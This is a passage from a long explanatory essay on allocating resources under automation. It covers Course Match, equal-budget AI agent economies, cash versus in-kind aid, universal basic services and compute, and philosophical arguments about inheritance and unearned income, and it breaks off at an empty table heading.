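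Wharton adopted a version of Budish's method in 2013. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works for about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses. Students rate the courses, and a computer gives them randomly varied budgets, searches for prices and buys each student the best timetable they can afford. A student may still envy someone else's timetable, but in Budish's original method, removing a single course from that timetable would end the envy. Wharton deliberately gives second-year students larger budgets than first-years.

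| Wharton | Token auction, 2012–13 | Course Match, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who rated the system fair | 28% | 65% |
| Students satisfied with their timetable | 45% | 64% |
| Second-years with none of the 20 dearest courses, autumn | 32% | 13% |
| Gini coefficient of first-years' timetables, autumn | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally students shared the courses, valued at their token prices. The table compares different years, so some of the change may come from different students or courses. But perceived fairness rose a lot, which fits the more even spread of popular courses.

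The method took a lot of computing at first, with seven large servers running for 48 hours for the spring 2014 timetable. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every such problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Real timetables have proved easier than the worst case. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, solved the largest timetabling problems they had in under an hour on a laptop.

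Their faster program also let them test whether students could gain by lying. In theory, a student has almost nothing to gain in a large enough market, but that would require far more students than any school has. So the researchers wrote a second program that changed a student's ratings a little at a time and checked whether the student got a better timetable.

It found few or no ways for students to gain by lying at two schools, but a simple way at a third. The new method adjusted budgets slightly to fill every course, under a rule that no student could envy another with a worse random rank. Students could understate how much they liked a course with spare places, and so seem to envy someone they didn't. They would still get the course, and the program might change the outcome in their favour to remove the false envy. The researchers largely fixed this by changing how the program treats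 courses with spare places when it checks for envy.

The researchers had worked on the method for more than a year without noticing the trick. A complicated system may be hard for students to game, but its designers may also miss its weaknesses. Two of the researchers, including Budish, are founding directors of the company that sells the software, so tests by outsiders would be useful.

Students also have to describe accurately what they want. Someone choosing 5 courses from 25 has 53,130 possible combinations, and may want one course only if it comes with another. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) tests using language models to turn students' written descriptions into preferences that the allocation program can use. For example, a student can write that two courses cover similar topics and that they don't want both.

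### AI agents with equal budgets

AI agents could also bid on people's behalf. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which each user's agent would spend on shared resources such as computing power or priority for urgent tasks. The idea builds on an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result should be envy-free, meaning that no user would prefer another's resources and leftover currency to their own.

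Agents could also make deals that people wouldn't have time for. If two users want the same holiday apartment, one agent might give it up in return for some of the other's currency, then spend that on something its user wants more.

Even with equal budgets, some agents would bid better than others. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. If a good agent pays 60 units for what a weaker one buys for 100, its user can buy about 67 percent more with the same budget. The currency would also leave out people who have no agent or don't want one to act for them.

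A central program like Course Match could remove much of the bidding advantage, since it finds the prices first and then buys for everyone. Better agents might still describe their users' wishes more accurately, or find profitable lies like the one that Budish and his colleagues missed. An AI agent could try thousands of small changes to its user's stated preferences, much as the researchers' program did. Feeding America took a simpler approach by offering to have an employee bid for any food bank that found the auction too difficult. A public agent could likewise bid for people who can't afford a good agent of their own.

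The currency would also have to be exchangeable for ordinary money, because agents will need to buy things from businesses that don't accept it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest regulating these exchanges. If users could buy the virtual currency freely, the rich would soon have larger budgets. Even if buying it were banned, they could get more in other ways, such as paying to use other people's accounts.

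## Which goods should people receive directly instead of money?

People who bid with points can still choose what to spend them on. Governments often leave less choice and provide help in kind, giving people the good itself, such as a school place or an operation. In *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, Currie and Gahvari (2008) found that about 93 percent of American public spending on children in 2002, including spending on state schools, was in kind.

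### Why economists usually prefer cash

A family that spends $300 a month on food gains as much from a $100 box of groceries as from $100 in cash, because it can buy $100 less food and spend that money on shoes. Another family would spend only $60 on food even if it had an extra $100, so the box gives it $40 more food than it would choose to buy. The box is worth less to that family than cash unless it can sell the surplus at full price. Neither family is ever better off with the box than with cash, so a government needs some other reason to send one.

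A government may provide goods instead of money because it wants to guarantee everyone a minimum. Song shows that handing out exactly the minimum uses the fewest resources. If someone with no food would spend half of any payment on food, the government has to pay them $20 to ensure they get $10 worth. They can spend the other $10 on something else they want, but taxpayers still have to fund it.

### Offers that only some people accept

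A free good can reach people in need without anyone checking their incomes, as long as everyone else turns it down. Suppose a small flat rents for $600 a month and a large one for $1,500. A poor household would pay at most $700 for a small flat and can't afford a large one, so it would accept a small flat for free. A rich household values a small flat at $800 and a large one at $2,500. It would turn down the free small flat because it gains $1,000 by renting a large one, compared with $800 from the free one.

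The government now offers small flats free to anyone who gives up renting privately. The poor household accepts, but the rich one refuses because the free flat is worth $800 to it, less than the $1,000 it gains from renting privately. If the government instead offered a $600 voucher towards any flat, both households would take it and its bill would double.

Kang and Watt (2024), in *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution*, work out when it is worthwhile for a government to offer a good directly even though private firms can supply it at the same cost. In their model, the government gives each person a welfare weight and values a dollar of public money according to what else it could do with that dollar. It can't hand out cash within the programme, and people choose either the programme or the private market.

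The government can improve on the private market whenever it values an extra unit of money for somebody more than an extra unit of public money. For a good like housing, which richer people want more of, the best programme may have up to three parts. People who want the least get a basic version free, people in the middle get better versions at a subsidised price, and the richest buy privately.

The free version is always worth offering if the average weight exceeds the value of public money. It can be worth offering even when the average is lower, because of the private market. A government that controlled all housing could charge extra for large flats. When tenants can rent elsewhere, it has to offer them a better deal than private landlords do. It can cut the price of the smallest flats, but once those are free, it can improve the offer for their tenants only by making the flats better.

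### When people can top up

Tenants in public housing usually can't pay extra for another bedroom, but people who receive food stamps can add their own money to buy more food. Kang and Watt (2026) examine the effect of allowing such top-ups in *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution*. If people can take a small free amount and buy the rest privately, any benefit aimed at someone who wants a little also goes to everyone who wants more. The government therefore has to consider the average weight it places on that group.

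The table shows two goods, each with three equally large groups of people.

| | Housing | Disability care |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of people who want the least | 2 | 0.6 |
| Weight of people in the middle | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of people who want the most | 0.6 | 2 |
| Test without topping up: highest weight | 2 | 2 |
| Test with topping up: highest average of a group and all those who want more | 1.2 | 2 |

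If a dollar of public money is worth $1.50, the government should intervene in both housing and disability care when it can ban recipients from buying extra privately. If it can't, it should intervene only in disability care. The people who want the most care are the ones the government most wants to help, so it loses nothing by letting them buy extra. For housing, only the ban keeps rich people out of the programme.

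If a government can pay everyone an equal basic income, each dollar it pays out is worth the average weight, 1.2 in the table, so public money is always worth at least that much to it. For a good like housing, a free basic version that people can top up is then no better than paying out the money, but a version they can't top up can still be better if the poorest people's weight is high enough.

More concern for the poor can shrink the best programme. Suppose the weight of the group that wants the least housing rises from 2 to 2.3 and the weight of the group that wants the most falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the average stays at 1.2. Kang and Watt show that when topping up is allowed, the best programme then stays the same size or shrinks, because more of the leaked benefit goes to people the government now cares less about.

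A ban also has drawbacks. Somebody has to check what people buy privately, and a poor family that has saved enough for one more room can't spend the money on it without losing its free flat.

### Food boxes and cash in rural Mexico

*Testing Paternalism* (Cunha, 2012) analyses an experiment in which the Mexican government compared food with cash in 208 poor villages, assigned at random, between 2003 and 2005. In some villages, poor households received a monthly box of ten foods, including beans, rice, cooking oil and fortified powdered milk. In others they received 150 pesos a month, about $15, and in the rest they received nothing. The government planned to offer nutrition classes in only some of the food villages, but many of the others held them too, so Cunha treats all the food villages as one group.

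The box cost the government about 150 pesos wholesale but would have cost about 205 pesos in local shops, so Cunha scaled up the effects of the cash before comparing them with those of the box.

After this adjustment, he found no clear difference in households' total food consumption, though the mix of foods differed. The beans in the box mostly replaced beans that people would have bought, but the box held far more powdered milk than they would have chosen. Children in the food villages took in more iron and zinc, probably from the milk. After about a year of aid, however, their height, weight, sick days and anaemia rates were not meaningfully better than those of children in the cash villages. A year may be too short for height to change much, though it is long enough for anaemia to improve.

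Households that received cash spent very little of it on alcohol, tobacco or junk food. They spent most of it on nutritious food such as fruit and vegetables, which the box did not contain.

The experiment also shows why buying in bulk may save less than it seems to. The government paid 150 pesos for food worth 205, but *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) reports that recipients valued the box, on average, at about 150 pesos in cash. The mismatch between its contents and what people wanted cancelled out the wholesale discount. Delivering food also cost at least 18 percent more than delivering cash.

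Economies of scale are a stronger reason to provide services directly when people can't easily buy them individually. Trammell and Ho cite public transport and police protection as examples. A bus line costs nearly as much to run for ten passengers as for forty.

### Protection against rising prices

Giving a village cash increases its demand for food, while delivering boxes of food also increases the supply. Cunha and his co-authors found that the boxes lowered the prices of the foods in them by about 4 percent, whereas cash barely changed prices.

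Nearly all of this effect came from the poorer and more remote villages. There, the foods in the box were about 5 percent cheaper than they would have been with cash, and cash raised overall food prices by 1.5 percent. For people who bought their food, getting boxes instead of cash was worth an extra 14 percent of the transfer, but households that grew food to sell were worse off. The estimates for these villages are imprecise, but they are consistent with the villages having few shops and weak links to outside markets. Cunha and colleagues suggest that a basic income might have similar effects in poor American neighbourhoods with few grocery shops.

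Goods can also protect people from price rises that the programme did not cause. If rice costs $1 a kilo, $10 buys ten kilos. If the price then doubles, $10 buys only five, while a family that receives ten kilos of rice directly still gets ten. Gadenne, Norris and colleagues (2021), in *In-Kind Transfers as Insurance*, found that when Indian states expanded their supply of subsidised grain, poor households' calorie intake depended less on local prices. A government could instead raise cash payments in line with prices, but payments tied to a national price index would not keep up with a price rise caused by a shortage in one valley.

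A housing voucher offers little of this protection, because it adds no homes. To hold rents down, a government has to build.

### Other trials of cash, vouchers and food

Hidrobo et al. (2014) compared cash, food vouchers and food in two urban areas of Ecuador. All three improved diets. Food increased calorie intake the most but also cost the most to deliver, while vouchers increased variety the most. The 3,642 beneficiaries made up only about 2 percent of the local population, so the trial could show little about effects on local prices.

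In a much larger experiment in Indonesia, vouchers worked better than sacks of rice. *Electronic Food Vouchers* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) studied 105 districts that switched from rice to vouchers at randomly chosen times. Local leaders had often divided the rice among more households than the rules allowed, which is harder to do with an electronic card. After the switch, the intended households received nearly 50 percent more aid. Among the poorest 15 percent of households, the poverty rate fell by a fifth.

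These trials give little support to the idea that poor adults should receive goods because they would waste money. However, the trials took place in countries where food was a large part of people's budgets, and they tested only months or a few years of aid. They provide less evidence about education or medical care, where the effects of a bad decision may not appear for decades.

### Guarding people against bad choices

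The case for overriding choice is stronger when the person choosing isn't the one who benefits. A child can't spend a basic income, and a parent may spend it on something else. Currie and Gahvari add that parents may also ignore how a child's education benefits the rest of the economy. Under full automation that second argument would be much weaker, but the child would still benefit from learning to read.

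An adult who receives cash may not buy health insurance, knowing that a hospital won't leave them to die. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. If society is going to pay for treatment anyway, it may as well provide the insurance and deduct its cost from the cash payment.

Taxpayers may care more about whether poor people eat than about whether they are content. In an example from Currie and Gahvari, a rich household has $525 and a poor one has $100. Each wants to split its money equally between food and everything else, and the rich household also cares how much the poor one eats. If the rich household gives $125 in cash, the poor one spends $112.50 on food. If it gives $125 worth of food instead, the poor household eats all of it and spends its own $100 on other things.

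In the example, receiving food instead of cash hurts the poor household about as much as losing $1.40, while the rich household would pay about $2.60 for the change. Both would therefore prefer that the poor household receive $125 of food plus $2 in cash rather than $125 in cash. Currie and Gahvari conclude that paternalism and donors' preferences of this kind are the main explanations for in-kind programmes. These explanations do not necessarily justify the programmes, because the same reasoning would let taxpayers pay to influence how poor people dress.

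### Goods that people should hold equally

In 1970 the economist James Tobin gave the name "specific egalitarianism" to the view that certain goods should be shared more equally than income. Votes are the clearest example, because if people could sell them, buyers would gain influence and other voters would lose it. Tobin thought the case was also strong for scarce necessities, such as food in wartime. When producers could make more of a good, he was much more willing to give people money instead.

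Tobin didn't want goods to replace cash. He combined equal distribution of essentials with a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes with cash and leaves market prices alone (Dimand, 2003, *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*). If automation made food abundant, his reasoning would clearly favour giving people money to buy food over giving them food directly.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer went further in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), arguing that each kind of good has its own principle of distribution, which comes from what the good means to a society. A review in The New York Review of Books lists some of these principles: medicine should go to people who need it, university places to the talented, honours to those who deserve them, and wealth to people with skill and luck in the market. Walzer could accept a large fortune as long as its owner couldn't use it to bribe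 a judge or pay for a better surgeon. He called the laws and customs that stop such deals "blocked exchanges".

The usual argument for giving cash is that it respects people's choices. A healthy 30-year-old might prefer a year of travel to the right to an expensive operation at 85, and a ban on selling that right leaves them with something they want less. But what people choose to sell may depend on how poor they are. During the American Civil War, a man drafted into the Union army could avoid service by paying $300 or hiring a substitute. A poor man who became a substitute presumably thought he gained by it, but he might have refused if he had been as rich as the man he replaced.

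A ban on selling votes or jury verdicts would still make sense if everyone had the same amount of money, because such sales harm people who took no part in them. It is much less clear that a ban on selling the operation at 85 would. Arneson (2016), in *On complex equality*, makes a related point against Walzer, that a society can give everyone equal purchasing power and still forbid the sale of votes. Blocking some exchanges is therefore no substitute for reducing income inequality. Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, thinks Walzer was wrong to sort goods by whether money can buy them, and argues that a society should be willing to question what its goods mean.

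Walzer's approach also gives little guidance on how much of a good to provide. Dworkin objects that if health care comes before everything else and everyone must have it equally, a society would have to keep spending until another dollar bought no improvement in health. If machines kept inventing treatments, that spending could have no limit. Dworkin proposed instead to provide as much care as people would insure themselves for if they had equal wealth and knew the risks. His method uses the idea of equal incomes to decide how much to give in kind.

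### Universal basic services

In 2017 the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London proposed adding to Britain's free public services, which already included health care and schools. It called the plan universal basic services and estimated the cost of four additions.

| Addition | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Phone, internet and television licence for everyone | £20 billion |
| 1.5 million new social homes, free of rent | £13 billion |
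| Free local buses for everyone | £5 billion |
| Meals for households that go short of food | £4 billion |

The total of £42 billion was about 2.3 percent of national income. The same money would have paid each of Britain's 66 million people a basic income of only £12 a week. The institute estimated that someone who relied on all the new services would save £126 a week.

Services look ten times as good as cash in this comparison mainly because most people would never get the free homes or meals, which the plan limits to people in need. A government could target cash at the same people. Nearly half the budget would go on phones, internet and television, which most households already paid for, so for them this part of the plan would be much the same as cash.

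In *The Case for Universal Basic Services* (2020), Anna Coote and Andrew Percy gave a higher figure, about 4.3 percent of national income, largely because they added childcare and care for disabled and older adults. The cost of care depends mostly on staff, so automation could make it far cheaper if people accepted machines as carers. Care could become the most expensive service if they insisted on human carers.

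The institute planned to fund its package by starting income tax at £4,300 a year instead of about £11,500. Most of the taxed income is wages, so under full automation the money would have to come from elsewhere. The mix of services in the package would also change, because machines could make meals and internet access so cheap that a small cash payment would cover them, while homes in popular places would still need land.

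### Universal basic compute

In 2024 Altman suggested that people might receive computing power instead of a basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future AI model's capacity, which they could use, resell or donate to causes such as cancer research. The next year he imagined dividing 8 quintillion tokens a year among the world's 8 billion people, which would give each person a billion tokens a year, or about 2.7 million a day.

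People may come to depend on AI for medical advice, teaching or help with official forms, and part of the token allowance would meet that need. But if 50,000 tokens a day were enough, a person would use less than 2 percent of their allowance for it. A free public AI service could meet the same need without making people budget tokens.

If people couldn't trade their shares, equal shares would also serve people with unequal needs badly, as equal points do. Suppose a blind man needs three times as much computing as his neighbour because an assistant describes his surroundings all day. In Song's model he should get 75 percent of the computing the two receive, but equal budgets would give him only 50 percent.

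People could also try to earn a living from their share of computing power, perhaps by running an AI agent that designs websites for small firms. But if anyone can rent the same amount for $1,000, competition will push the price of that work down towards $1,000. Owners would earn more only if they had something others lacked, such as a good idea or loyal customers. Everyone else would earn about as much by renting out their share.

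A person with no use for their computing allowance would want to sell their tokens. At $1 per million tokens, a billion tokens would bring in $1,000 a year, and the allowances of all 8 billion people would be worth $8 trillion. If heavy selling or better chips and software cut the price by 90 percent, each person would get only $100. A fixed share of the world's computing capacity would hold its value better than a fixed number of tokens, because it would grow with the industry. But chips go out of date quickly, so the share would have to include new machines every year, which would make it much like a stake in the companies that own them.

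An allowance of computing tokens that people couldn't resell would be worth nothing to someone who had no use for it, and some chips might sit idle. If people could resell their tokens, the allowance would amount to a cash payment whose size depended on the price of computing. Recipients would then bear the risk of that price falling, whereas the government would bear it under a basic income.

Computing power might still be better than cash if it gave people some control over the machines. But an allowance held as credit in an AI company's data centre gives them very little control, because the company could close their accounts.

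## On what grounds can people claim a share without working?

Workers can say that they earned their pay. People who receive cash, shares or computing power without working need another justification, as do people who live on an inheritance. Political philosophers have offered several, but they usually had an economy of workers in mind. O'Neill (2017) observes in *Philosophy and Public Policy after Piketty* that since the American philosopher John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, political philosophers have written much more about rewards for effort and talent than about capital and inheritance.

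To compare the justifications under full automation, suppose machines return 20 percent a year and every citizen has a stake in a public fund that they cannot sell. The stake is worth $200,000 and pays $40,000 a year. Mara saves $10,000 a year for ten years, while Tom spends his whole dividend. Each year, Mara and later her heirs spend a quarter of what her savings earn and reinvest the rest, so the savings grow by 15 percent a year.

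Sixty years after Mara started, her only grandchild, Nadia, has about $220 million. Tom's only grandchild, Leo, has only his stake in the fund. Nadia is about 1,100 times as rich as Leo, although their grandparents received the same payments. She can spend $11 million a year while her fortune keeps growing, and he can spend $40,000.

### What do owners, inventors and past workers deserve?

Many people think income should reflect what a person contributes. The economist Gregory Mankiw defended this view in *Defending the One Percent* (2013). The view justifies wages better than returns on machines, because the machine does the work and the owner only allows its use.

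Owners might still deserve something for saving. Mara gave up $100,000 of spending, and that money paid for machines that would not otherwise exist. Nadia saves too, but she gives up much less, since she has $11 million a year to spend. Saving therefore justifies a reward for Mara much better than it justifies Nadia's fortune.

Inventors may deserve more than they get. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created. But inventors deserve credit only for the value that would not exist without them. If an invention adds $1 trillion a year to output and someone else would have made it five years later, the inventor contributed five years of that extra output, or $5 trillion.

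Past workers built the power stations and wrote much of the text that AI systems learned from, so they could reasonably ask for generous pensions. Their grandchildren have a weaker case, because they did none of this work. Anyone who thinks Leo can inherit a claim from workers in his family has to explain why Nadia can't inherit one from Mara.

Piketty's complaint about inherited wealth also changes. O'Neill recalls Piketty's example from Balzac's novel *Père Goriot*, in which a scoundrel tells a poor law student that he will get further by marrying an heiress than by studying. If nobody could earn a living by studying, banning inheritance would make incomes more equal but no more deserved. Trammell and Patel expect income in such an economy to have almost nothing to do with merit.

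If little human labour were needed, poverty would be no more deserved than wealth. Arneson's *Egalitarianism and Undeserving Poor* (1997) describes a near-consensus that no able-bodied person should live on welfare for long, but that view assumes jobs are available.

### Should a surfer get paid?

Reciprocity is the idea that people who benefit from others' efforts owe something in return. Rawls applied it to leisure in a 1988 footnote quoted in *Why Surfers Should Not Matter* (2023). He wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must support themselves and have no right to public funds.

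Rawls proposed counting leisure as part of a person's share. If a standard working day is eight hours, a surfer who refuses to work has eight more hours of leisure than a worker. Rawls would treat those hours as equal in value to the share of the worst-off workers, so the surfer already has as much as they do. Under full automation everyone has the extra eight hours, so by Rawls's own accounting the surfer no longer has an advantage.

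The social theorist Jon Elster objected in 1986 that an unconditional income would let lazy people exploit hard-working ones. The philosopher Van Parijs defended such an income in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991). He imagined two people, Crazy and Lazy, with equal plots of land. Suppose each has ten hectares, and Crazy wants to farm as much land as possible. If Lazy keeps two hectares and rents the other eight to Crazy for $500 each per year, Lazy receives $4,000 a year without working, but the money is payment for Lazy's own share of the land.

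Van Parijs extended the argument to jobs, which are also valuable when there are too few of them. If a job pays $3,000 a month and an equally able unemployed person would do it for $2,000, the worker gets $1,000 a month just for having the job. Van Parijs would tax that part of the pay and share it. BIEN, a network of basic income researchers and supporters, discusses a reply from David Piachaud, who thinks Van Parijs ignores the difference between people who can't find a job and people who don't want one.

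In *Liberal Equality, Exploitation, and the Case for an Unconditional Basic Income*, the political theorist White (1997) argued that Van Parijs had not answered the charge of exploitation. Land can bring in rent without its owner working, but a job pays nothing unless someone does it. Sharing the value of jobs therefore means sharing the proceeds of other people's work.

However, Karl Widerquist reports in *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income* that White conceded that an income funded from natural resources and past wealth largely escapes the charge of exploitation. White objected that these sources could not pay for an adequate income. Under full automation they would pay for everything, so his concession would cover the whole economy. He has since softened his view even for an economy with workers. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income*, he finds that three replies,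 including one based on inherited assets, together make a powerful answer to the charge.

Widerquist also points out that property owners already live without having to work. A reciprocity requirement that rules out Tom's dividend also rules out Nadia's returns.

Savers, like workers, could complain of exploitation. In *Who Exploits Who*, Widerquist discusses the philosopher Gijs van Donselaar's definition, under which one person exploits another if the first is better off, and the second worse off, than if they had never had anything to do with each other. By this definition, Tom does not exploit Mara while he lives on the public fund, because he gains nothing from her. If the government cut the fund and taxed Mara's savings to pay him instead, he would gain from her and she would lose. She might then reply to his thanks much as Elster's workers would. It therefore matters that her savings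 came from a dividend she had not worked for either, and grew with the help of technology she did not invent.

The older form of the objection would also apply if automation were incomplete. In *Should surfers be ostracized?*, Birnbaum (2011) worries about schemes that succeed only because some people choose to do necessary tasks that most people dislike equally. Suppose machines did 95 percent of today's work and the rest was unpleasant. If the remaining work were shared equally, someone who now works 40 hours a week would work only two. A society could ask for those two hours or pay volunteers well, but it would have little reason to withhold a whole income from people who refused.

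Lister (2020) argues in *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income* that the objection works only if reciprocity limits what people owe to others who won't do their part. If reciprocity were only a duty to contribute, people could give up the payment and owe nothing. When no work needs doing, nobody is refusing to do their part.

### Who inherits the earth, and what people have learned?

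Common inheritance gives people a claim even if they have contributed nothing. The revolutionary writer Thomas Paine based a detailed plan on this idea in *Agrarian Justice*, written in the 1790s. He argued that the earth was originally common property and that farmers owned only the improvements they made. He concluded that landowners should keep the land, because nobody can separate the improvements from the soil, but that they owed everyone else a ground-rent.

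Paine wanted to give every person, rich or poor, £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. He took an estimate of £1,300 million for England's total wealth and assumed that it passed to heirs about once every thirty years, so that £43 million was inherited each year. A 10 percent levy on these inheritances, with about another 10 percent when the heirs were distant relatives or strangers, would raise £5.7 million. The payments would cost £5.35 million, leaving the rest for younger people who were blind or disabled. His contemporary Thomas Spence attacked the plan as too moderate.

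Paine thought that cultivation had made land ten times as valuable, so by his estimate the common share was only a tenth of its value even then. Today natural resources, not counting urban land, account for under 5 percent of income. Divided equally, that would give each person less than $4,000 a year in a country with an average income of $80,000.

Paine's second argument covers machines as well as land. He argued that people who accumulate more than their own hands produce owe part of it to society, because a person alone on an island, or even on a whole continent, could not become rich. He did not say how large that part should be.

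In *UBI and Flat Tax*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon compared rich and poor countries and concluded that about 90 percent of income in rich ones comes from shared knowledge, institutions and connections. He argued that a 90 percent income tax would be morally defensible, but proposed 70 percent instead. He estimated that this would fund the American government and pay every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. Taxpayers would keep 30 percent of their income, three times the share he guessed they had earned.

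Simon's 90 percent is less precise than it sounds. A rich country that lost its knowledge might lose 90 percent of its income, but one that lost its workers would lose nearly all of its income. These losses add up to far more than 100 percent, just as the robot and the worker got credit for more boxes than they moved. This objection is much weaker under full automation, because living workers no longer add anything.

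A harder objection is that even if nobody alive created the knowledge, it may belong to nobody rather than to everybody. Simon's best reply is that today's owners did not create it either, and he sees no moral basis for an unlimited right to inherit. *Philippe Van Parijs Replies* accepts Simon's idea of shared ownership and adds that a basic income based on it need not come only from dividends.

In the example, Mara gave up $100,000, and inherited technology helped turn it into $220 million. If Simon's 70 percent tax had always applied to the family's returns, and they had still reinvested three quarters of what was left, the money would have grown by 4.5 percent a year. Nadia would have about $1.1 million, and her total wealth would be between six and seven times Leo's. The drawback is that the economy would have fewer machines.

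### Does it matter how people got their property?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled only to what they fairly acquired when nobody owned it, what an owner freely gave or sold them, and what they are owed for a past injustice. In his example, a million fans each pay a basketball star 25 cents. The star receives $250,000, and Nozick saw nothing unfair in the resulting inequality.

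Mara spent nothing that belonged to Tom, and she gave her savings away freely. Under Nozick's argument, Nadia may keep everything if the fund had a just title to its capital. The argument is less favourable to Leo, who has a right to his dividend only if the fund owns its assets justly. But many fortunes and public holdings go back to conquest or theft, and Nozick accepted that correcting past injustice might require a lot of redistribution for a time.

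Nozick also set a limit on ownership. John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that people who take land from the commons must leave "enough, and as good" for others. In Nozick's weaker version, they must not leave others worse off than if nobody owned the land. The owner of the only remaining waterhole in a desert, for example, can't charge whatever he likes.

As long as people can sell their work, most of them live better than they would in a wilderness, so the proviso rarely applies. Under full automation, Leo could neither find a job nor farm land that others owned. If he also had no dividend, the owners would owe him something, but it might not be much, since a person could perhaps get the equivalent of $1,000 a year by foraging on unowned land. Paine's payment also compensates people shut out from land, but he asked for the value of their share of the land, which could be much more.

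The philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked Nozick's choice of comparison. Suppose two people share a field and each gets $10 worth of food. One of them takes the field, raises output to $30, pays the other $11 and keeps $19. Nobody is worse off than before, so Nozick's proviso allows it. But taking the field first is a weak reason for getting $19 instead of $11, since the other person could have taken it first, or they could have run it together and had $15 each.

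Nozick later became more doubtful about inheritance, and in *The Examined Life* (1989) he proposed that people should be able to leave what they had earned themselves but not what they had inherited. Suppose Mara died 35 years after she began saving and left her son $6.7 million, and he later left $220 million to Nadia. If the tax office subtracted only the $6.7 million, Nadia would still inherit $213 million. If it also subtracted the returns on that sum, she would inherit nothing. When returns are high, the rule has almost no effect unless it covers them too. The legal scholar Fleischer thinks libertarians exaggerate the case for treating inheritances differently from earnings.

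### Dworkin's island

Dworkin started from equal shares. He imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who each receive the same number of clamshells to bid with for everything there. Andrew Williams explains in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* that the auctioneer keeps dividing the lots until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. The result is envy-free, like the division with equal points.

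People with equal resources do not end up equally happy, and Dworkin thought they had no right to be. He describes Louis, who has cultivated expensive tastes and needs more resources than others to be as content as they are. A rule of equal happiness would take resources from everyone else to satisfy Louis's tastes. Under a rule of equal resources, he can still choose those tastes, but he has to satisfy them from his own share.

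Cohen replied that some people never chose their tastes. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, retells Cohen's example of Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing. Photography costs more, and Paul can't make himself enjoy fishing. Cohen would compensate Paul because his disadvantage is bad luck, but Dworkin would not, because he thinks people should take responsibility for their tastes, chosen or not.

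Automation would settle this quarrel by making cameras cheap, but some people would still have expensive tastes for goods in fixed supply. A woman who grew up by the sea may be miserable inland, and her dividend may not cover the rent on a seafront flat. If the government pays the difference, someone else who wants the flat goes without.

An auction also can't equalise bodies or talents. Dworkin compensates for this with the same insurance test he uses for health care, in which nobody knows their own risks in advance. If one person in fifty will need care that costs $50,000 a year, full cover costs each person $1,000 a year. The government could deduct that from everyone's $40,000 dividend and pay for the care.

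People on the island could also insure against low earnings. High earners would pay larger premiums, so the scheme would work much like a progressive income tax, as First Things' review of *Sovereign Virtue* explains. Under full automation nobody would need this insurance, because talent would no longer bring in any income. The main economic risk left to insure against would be inheriting little wealth.

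Dworkin's principle gives different answers for the two generations. Tom could have saved as Mara did but preferred to spend, so he has no complaint against her. Leo would much rather have Nadia's wealth but never had the chance to choose it. Clayton notes that Dworkin later used the insurance idea to defend a progressive inheritance tax. If one person in a thousand is born to a $220 million fortune, pooling these fortunes would give everyone $220,000, which would more than double Leo's wealth. Someone who did not know which family they would be born into would probably choose to pool most of the money, but perhaps not all of it, since full pooling would have given Mara's family less reason to save.

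Such a tax does restrict what Mara can do with her equal share, since she may not spend all of it on a grandchild, though Tom may spend his on himself. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti report that Clayton counts leaving an inheritance as one legitimate ambition among others, but still expects a steeply progressive tax to be justified. In *Dworkin's Equality of Resources Beyond Private Property*, Jarrett goes further and argues that common ownership suits Dworkin's principle better than equal private shares.

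### Does the gap matter if everyone has enough?

Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that people should have enough, and that how they compare with others has no moral importance in itself. In his example of how equality can be disastrous, ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If the medicine were divided equally, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight.

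Paine likewise wrote, "I care not how affluent some may be," as long as their wealth made nobody miserable. Mowshowitz, in the same tradition, does not care whether other people own galaxies.

If $40,000 a year is enough for a good life, Frankfurt would see no problem in Nadia's fortune. Critics such as Paula Casal object that his view gives no guidance on who should get anything extra. If a new machine produced another $10,000 a year, he would have no reason to give it to Leo rather than Nadia.

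Large gaps can also make an adequate income inadequate. Suppose Leo pays $12,000 a year in rent. If families like Nadia's buy up the land and double the rent, he has $16,000 left for everything else instead of $28,000. Frankfurt could accept a tax on Nadia for this reason, but only until Leo had enough again.

### Can people be equals when a few own most of the machines?

Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that equality should free people from domination and let them live together as equals, and that compensating everyone for bad luck misses this aim. In her view, citizens need enough to take part in public life and to avoid depending on someone else's goodwill. Once they securely have this much, she finds further differences in income much less troubling.

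Anderson expected most able-bodied adults to get their income by working. Without jobs they would need a secure payment instead, and would depend on whoever controlled it. A dividend that one official could cancel would give Leo an income but not equal standing with others.

If one family in a thousand saved as Mara's did and the rest saved nothing, those few families would own about 52 percent of all wealth, and therefore more than half of the machines. Nadia now spends enough on herself to match the yearly dividends of 275 people. Neufeld, reviewing Daniel Halliday's *The Inheritance of Wealth*, warns that large inheritances can turn a country that is legally a democracy into an aristocracy in practice. O'Neill finds a similar fear of oligarchy in Piketty.

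A government could try to keep money out of politics instead of taxing it, as Rawls suggested with public funding of campaigns and Walzer with blocked exchanges. That might work against donations, but it would do little about an owner who could threaten to move half the country's machines abroad.

### What should happen to Nadia's fortune?

| Ground | What Leo can claim | What Nadia can keep |
|---|---|---|
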